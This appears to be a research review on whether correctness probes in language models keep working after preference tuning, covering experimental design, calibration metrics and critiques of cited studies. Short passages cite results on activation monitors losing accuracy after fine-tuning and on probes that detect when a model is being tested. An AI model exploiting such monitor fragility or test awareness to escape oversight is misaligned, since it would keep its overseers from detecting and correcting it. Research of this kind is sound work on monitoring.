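Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests, but some of its lead comes from running the model several times for each prediction rather than from the feature it uses. Comparing the two probes isolates the effect of the feature. Moving the probe to the causal feature raised AUROC by an average of 0.07 over the ten tests. All of that gain came from the tasks on prices, recipients and factual recall, with no real difference on MMLU or an instruction-following task. MMLU covers many subjects that share little except their multiple-choice format, so Huang and colleagues could only partly explain how the model solves it, and most questions people ask an assistant are at least as varied.

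Causal features can also predict correctness without the model representing its chance of being right. In the price task, the model compares two numbers, and the researcher infers from the quality of that comparison that the answer is probably correct. Some early-layer features strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether or not its final answer is right.

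## Comparing a model before and after preference tuning

A probe fitted only to an aligned model can't show that the model retained a correctness signal from pretraining, because the signal may have come from later tuning. Kazei suspected this of the strong signal in Llama 3.2 3B.

### Setting up the comparison

The comparison needs the base model and, where the developer has released them, the checkpoints after each stage of tuning. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, and the researcher grades each checkpoint's own answers. With a base model and one aligned model, she can run four tests:

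| Probe fitted on | Probe tested on | What its AUROC measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base states, base answers | Base states, base answers | The signal before tuning |
| Aligned states, aligned answers | Aligned states, aligned answers | The signal a new probe can find after tuning |
| Base states, base answers | Aligned states, aligned answers | Whether the old probe still works |
| Base states, aligned answers | Base states, aligned answers | How well the base model's states predict the aligned model's success |

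In the last test, the base model serves as a peer. If the aligned model's states predict its success better than the base model's states do, they probably contain information about something that tuning changed. A tie is ambiguous because the aligned model inherited most of its knowledge from the base model, so the study also needs a peer from another model family.

Each model's answers need their own grades because tuning changes which questions a model gets right. If a researcher reuses one model's grades for both, one of the probes learns to predict the other model's mistakes, as apparently happened with the Mistral-7B base model in *The Alignment Paradox*. A chat model also refuses some questions that its base model would attempt, and a probe can often detect an upcoming refusal easily. Counting refusals as wrong answers can therefore make the correctness signal look stronger after tuning.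 The researcher should also report results for only the questions that both models attempted.

Prompts are hard to match because a base model usually continues text that starts with a few worked examples, while an aligned model uses a chat format with special markers. The last prompt token, where many probes take their input, therefore differs between the two. Giving both models the same prompt can put one at a disadvantage. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the logit margin of the tuned Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.887 with its usual chat prompt but only 0.60 with the base model's prompt. The tuned 4-billion-parameter model scored about 0.98 with either. The safest approach is to test each model with both prompts and attribute a change to tuning only if it appears with both.

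The comparison also requires rerunning every baseline on each model. Suppose the probe's AUROC is 0.80 before and after tuning, while a text-only baseline rises from 0.65 to 0.78. The probe's lead over that baseline has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.02. The same can happen when the baseline is the model's output probabilities or a peer probe.

Both probes should have the same number of training labels, and the comparison is worth repeating with different numbers. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 base model. The probe for the smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, while the probe for the largest needed about 240. Tuning might also change how many labels a probe needs. With only a few hundred labels, a signal that has become harder to learn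 would look like one that has disappeared.

Even a perfectly matched comparison between a base model and its chat version can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the chat version also went through instruction tuning. A cleaner design trains two copies of the same instruction-tuned checkpoint, one with preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses and the other with supervised training on the better responses alone. Each version needs several training runs to rule out chance differences. Any remaining difference comes from the preference objective and the worse responses it uses.

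### Refitting the probe or carrying it across

Refitting a probe to the aligned model can hide the loss of a correctness signal that the base model had. Suppose one activation in the base model is high for answers that are likely to be right. Tuning erases that signal but also teaches the model to begin unreliable answers with a hedge, and another activation marks the upcoming hedge. The refitted probe uses this second activation, so its AUROC stays high even though the original signal is gone. Refitting can also hide a partial loss if the new signal compensates for the weakening of the old one.

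Applying the base model's probe to the tuned model without refitting it can make a retained correctness estimate look lost. If tuning preserves the estimate but changes which activations encode it, the old probe's performance falls to chance.

Researchers should therefore report results for both the old probe and the refitted one. If the two work about equally well, and neither does much worse than the old probe did before tuning, then the same direction still predicts correctness. This is the best evidence of retention that probes alone can provide. If the refitted probe does well and the old one fails, the signal has either moved or been replaced. If both do badly, a linear probe can no longer detect much signal.

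The two methods gave different results in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, whose probes identify information that the model read earlier in the prompt. Over a run of reinforcement learning on code, a probe fitted to the starting model fell in accuracy from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the 0.150 drop. According to the paper, these figures don't separate movement from loss of information, since a refitted probe may also have found something new.

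Probes fitted before fine-tuning often perform worse after it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two instruction-tuned models to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that the model should refuse. After further fine-tuning with LoRA, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, compared with at most 3% when the weights were only stored at lower precision. Losses also varied by property: across all the updates, 57% of the personal-information probes lost that much, compared with 8% of the refusal probes. Retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so most of the losses came from shifts in where the hidden states encoded these properties.

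Realignment can help to tell a moved signal from a replaced one. The researcher runs both models on the same ungraded texts and fits a matrix A that estimates the base model's hidden state from the aligned model's:

h_base ≈ A · h_aligned.

She then applies the old probe to A · h_aligned. Because she fits A without grades, the fit can't select for whatever happens to predict correctness after tuning. A can restore a signal that tuning moved, but if tuning erased the signal, A can restore only what can be inferred from other features. Duan's label-free realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Realignment may work less well for correctness probes, because tuning can change the right label, whereas whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model.

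A small or statistically insignificant change doesn't prove retention. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.014. The 95% interval for the difference between two independent results is then about ±0.04, or somewhat less if both use the same questions. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and claim retention only if the interval excludes a loss that large.

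### Why equal ECE doesn't show retention

Suppose a base model and its aligned version each get half their answers right. A separate probe for each model sorts that model's answers into two equal groups and assigns each answer the fraction of correct answers in its group.

| Measure | Base model's probe | Aligned model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the upper group | 95% | 60% |
| Right answers in the lower group | 5% | 40% |
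| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.24 |

Both probes are perfectly calibrated, but the aligned model's probe barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. The base model's probe improves on that by 0.2025 and the aligned model's by only 0.01, which is 95% less. Researchers who measured only ECE would conclude that tuning had left calibration intact.

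Tuning usually changes the success rate π as well, which changes the Brier score of a constant prediction. A fairer measure divides by that score:

skill = 1 − Brier / (π(1 − π)).

A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the success rate. Here it falls from 0.81 to 0.04.

The ECE of a carried-over probe is more informative because the probe was fitted without grades from the aligned model. If its probabilities match the aligned model's success rates and its AUROC has not dropped, the aligned model retains a calibrated signal that the old probe can still use. A poor ECE is harder to interpret because it may reflect only a change in the success rate, which the base-rate correction can sometimes account for.

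### Questions whose outcome changed

Most questions have the same outcome before and after tuning, so shared difficulty can hide a change, just as it can hide a difference between two separate models. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares checkpoints on contrast sets, which contain only questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong.

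If the two checkpoints have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being right, and their outcomes are independent given those probabilities, then the chance that checkpoint 1 is the one that got the question right is

p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)].

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, the adjusted value is 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.73. Measuring calibration on the contrast set requires these adjusted values, because exactly half of the answers in the set are right no matter how accurate the checkpoints are.

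Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints from pretraining. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, they tested the confidence of Marin 8B, an open model, measured as the probability it gave its preferred answer. On the full set, this confidence scored an AUROC of 0.886, almost the same as the 0.890 of a predictor trained on the checkpoints under test. On the contrast sets, Marin 8B's confidence scored 0.760 and the trained predictor 0.825, a clear difference that did not show up on the full set.

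Contrast sets also allow a shortcut when one checkpoint is better overall. On TriviaQA, a rule that always favoured the later Marin checkpoint had an AUROC of 0.783 on the contrast sets. To expose this shortcut, Wang and colleagues also averaged their comparison of the two checkpoints' confidences separately over questions that the later checkpoint gained and questions that it lost. The rule scored 0 on this measure, no better than guessing.

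The same test would work for a base model and its preference-tuned version. With a probe refitted to each, the version that answered correctly would have to get the higher score, both on questions where tuning corrected the answer and on questions where it introduced an error. If tuning changes whether the answer is correct on only a few questions, the test will need a large pool of them.

### Truth directions before and after tuning

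The best evidence that a truth direction still works after tuning comes from tests on statements supplied by researchers. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base Llama-3.1-8B with a supervised-tuned version and the fully tuned Instruct version. They computed a truth direction in each model from five sets of simple true and false statements and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six sets. The base model's direction did as well on the tuned models' hidden states as their own directions did, averaging 93.2% accuracy against 92.7% for the Instruct model and 91.3% against 90.6% for the supervised version. Adding the base direction to the tuned models' hidden states also changed their answers about as effectively as adding their own.

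This test can detect when a direction from the base model doesn't carry over to the tuned model. When Du and colleagues added the base model's refusal direction to the Instruct model's hidden states, the Instruct model refused only 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% when they added its own refusal direction.

The truth result still doesn't show that the model retained calibration. The model was prompted to label each statement TRUE or FALSE, and the probe used the last token before that label, so the direction may partly represent the word the model is about to write. The probes also classified easy statements with fixed labels rather than the model's own doubtful answers, and accuracy doesn't measure calibration.

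Du and colleagues also looked for the source of the change in output confidence. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, scale the logits up or down without changing their order. If tuning had altered these neurons, it could have inflated the model's confidence while leaving its internal estimates unchanged. But the base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the same neurons could fire more or less strongly after tuning.

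Ying and colleagues found that tuning can change how a truth direction relates to other kinds of truth. They fitted factual truth probes within each model and tested them on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 for the 70B chat version and 0.59 for the 8B chat version. Probes on the 70B chat model were still nearly perfect on the domains they were trained on, so a before-and-after comparison that only refitted and retested probes on factual statements, without transfer tests, would have missed the change. Because the test used each model's own answers, some of the drop could reflect differences between the answers. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't show which stage caused the drop.

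### Correctness and output signals

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning can destroy the correctness signal, but its figures don't support that conclusion. The study compared reasoning models with the models they came from, using probes fitted at the last token of TriviaQA questions to predict whether each model would answer correctly. Probe accuracy fell after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone or reinforcement learning (RL) alone, and rose when the two were combined. The table lists probe accuracy beside each model's own accuracy on TriviaQA.

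| Reasoning model | Training | Probe accuracy, before and after | Model's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | SFT and RL | 68.1%, 70.8% | 68.1%, 70.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT and RL | 61.1%, 65.1% | 61.1%, 65.1% |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 54.5%, 34.4% | 54.5%, 34.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 53.9%, 15.5% | 45.4%, 15.5% |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | SFT only | 63.2%, 47.2% | 63.2%, 47.2% |

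Nine of the ten probe accuracies equal the model's own accuracy to the last digit. A probe that predicted success for every question would produce nearly these figures, and so would an error in copying the table. For the tuned MiMo model, always predicting failure would have been 84.5% accurate, compared with the reported 15.5%. The drops in probe accuracy therefore show that the models answered fewer questions correctly, but they are not evidence that the hidden states lost information about which questions the models answered correctly.

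The stages also would not support a claim about preference tuning, because the reinforcement learning rewarded checkable answers and the supervised training used reasoning from stronger models. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues compared the same model with its reasoning switched off and on, not before and after training. They used released models and acknowledge that they did not control the training data or the number of steps.

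*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had the tuned model's bias towards YES, so tuning did not introduce it. The base model's average margin was 2.6 standard deviations above the threshold, and its AUROC was 0.91. The tuned model's average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold, but this was measured with a different prompt, so it is unclear whether tuning made the bias worse. At 4 billion parameters, the base model's margins were centred close to the threshold and its accuracy was 91.4%. This comparison concerns the output margin and, like Ying's, does not separate the stages of tuning.

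### How few studies isolate preference tuning

Two studies with checkpoints from each stage suggest that supervised tuning changes hidden states more than preference tuning does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes that detect whether a model is being tested. In Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the probe directions after supervised tuning, after DPO and in the final reasoning model had pairwise cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, most of the change in OLMo-2-7B also came with supervised tuning. Failures to recall information from the prompt fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after supervised tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Probe accuracy jumped at the supervised stage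 and then levelled off.

If correctness signals behave in the same way, comparing a base model with a chat model mostly measures the effect of instruction tuning. But neither study probed correctness. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) didn't either. It found that refitted probes predicted human preferences between responses about equally well from pretrained and preference-tuned checkpoints, with accuracy usually differing by less than 3 points. Preference tuning teaches models these preferences, so one wouldn't expect it to erase them.

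Studies that better isolate a later training stage tend to measure only the model's output. Xie and colleagues trained copies of one instruction-tuned Qwen model on the same data with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO, and found that DPO damaged the calibration of the model's output probabilities. Their preference tuning was unusual because, for the trivia and grade-school mathematics questions, the worse response in each pair was an empty string. DPO therefore taught the model to prefer the right answer over no answer, rather than over a plausible wrong one. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning, but examined only stated confidence.

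*The Alignment Paradox* comes closest to testing the retained-calibration claim. It refitted correctness probes on Mistral-7B after DPO, but did not report their calibration or apply a probe fitted on one checkpoint to the other. None of these studies measures both the calibration and the discrimination of correctness probes on a model's own answers immediately before and after preference tuning. Developers have already released the checkpoints needed for such a test, including those for Tülu 3 and OLMo, so researchers could run it without training a language model.
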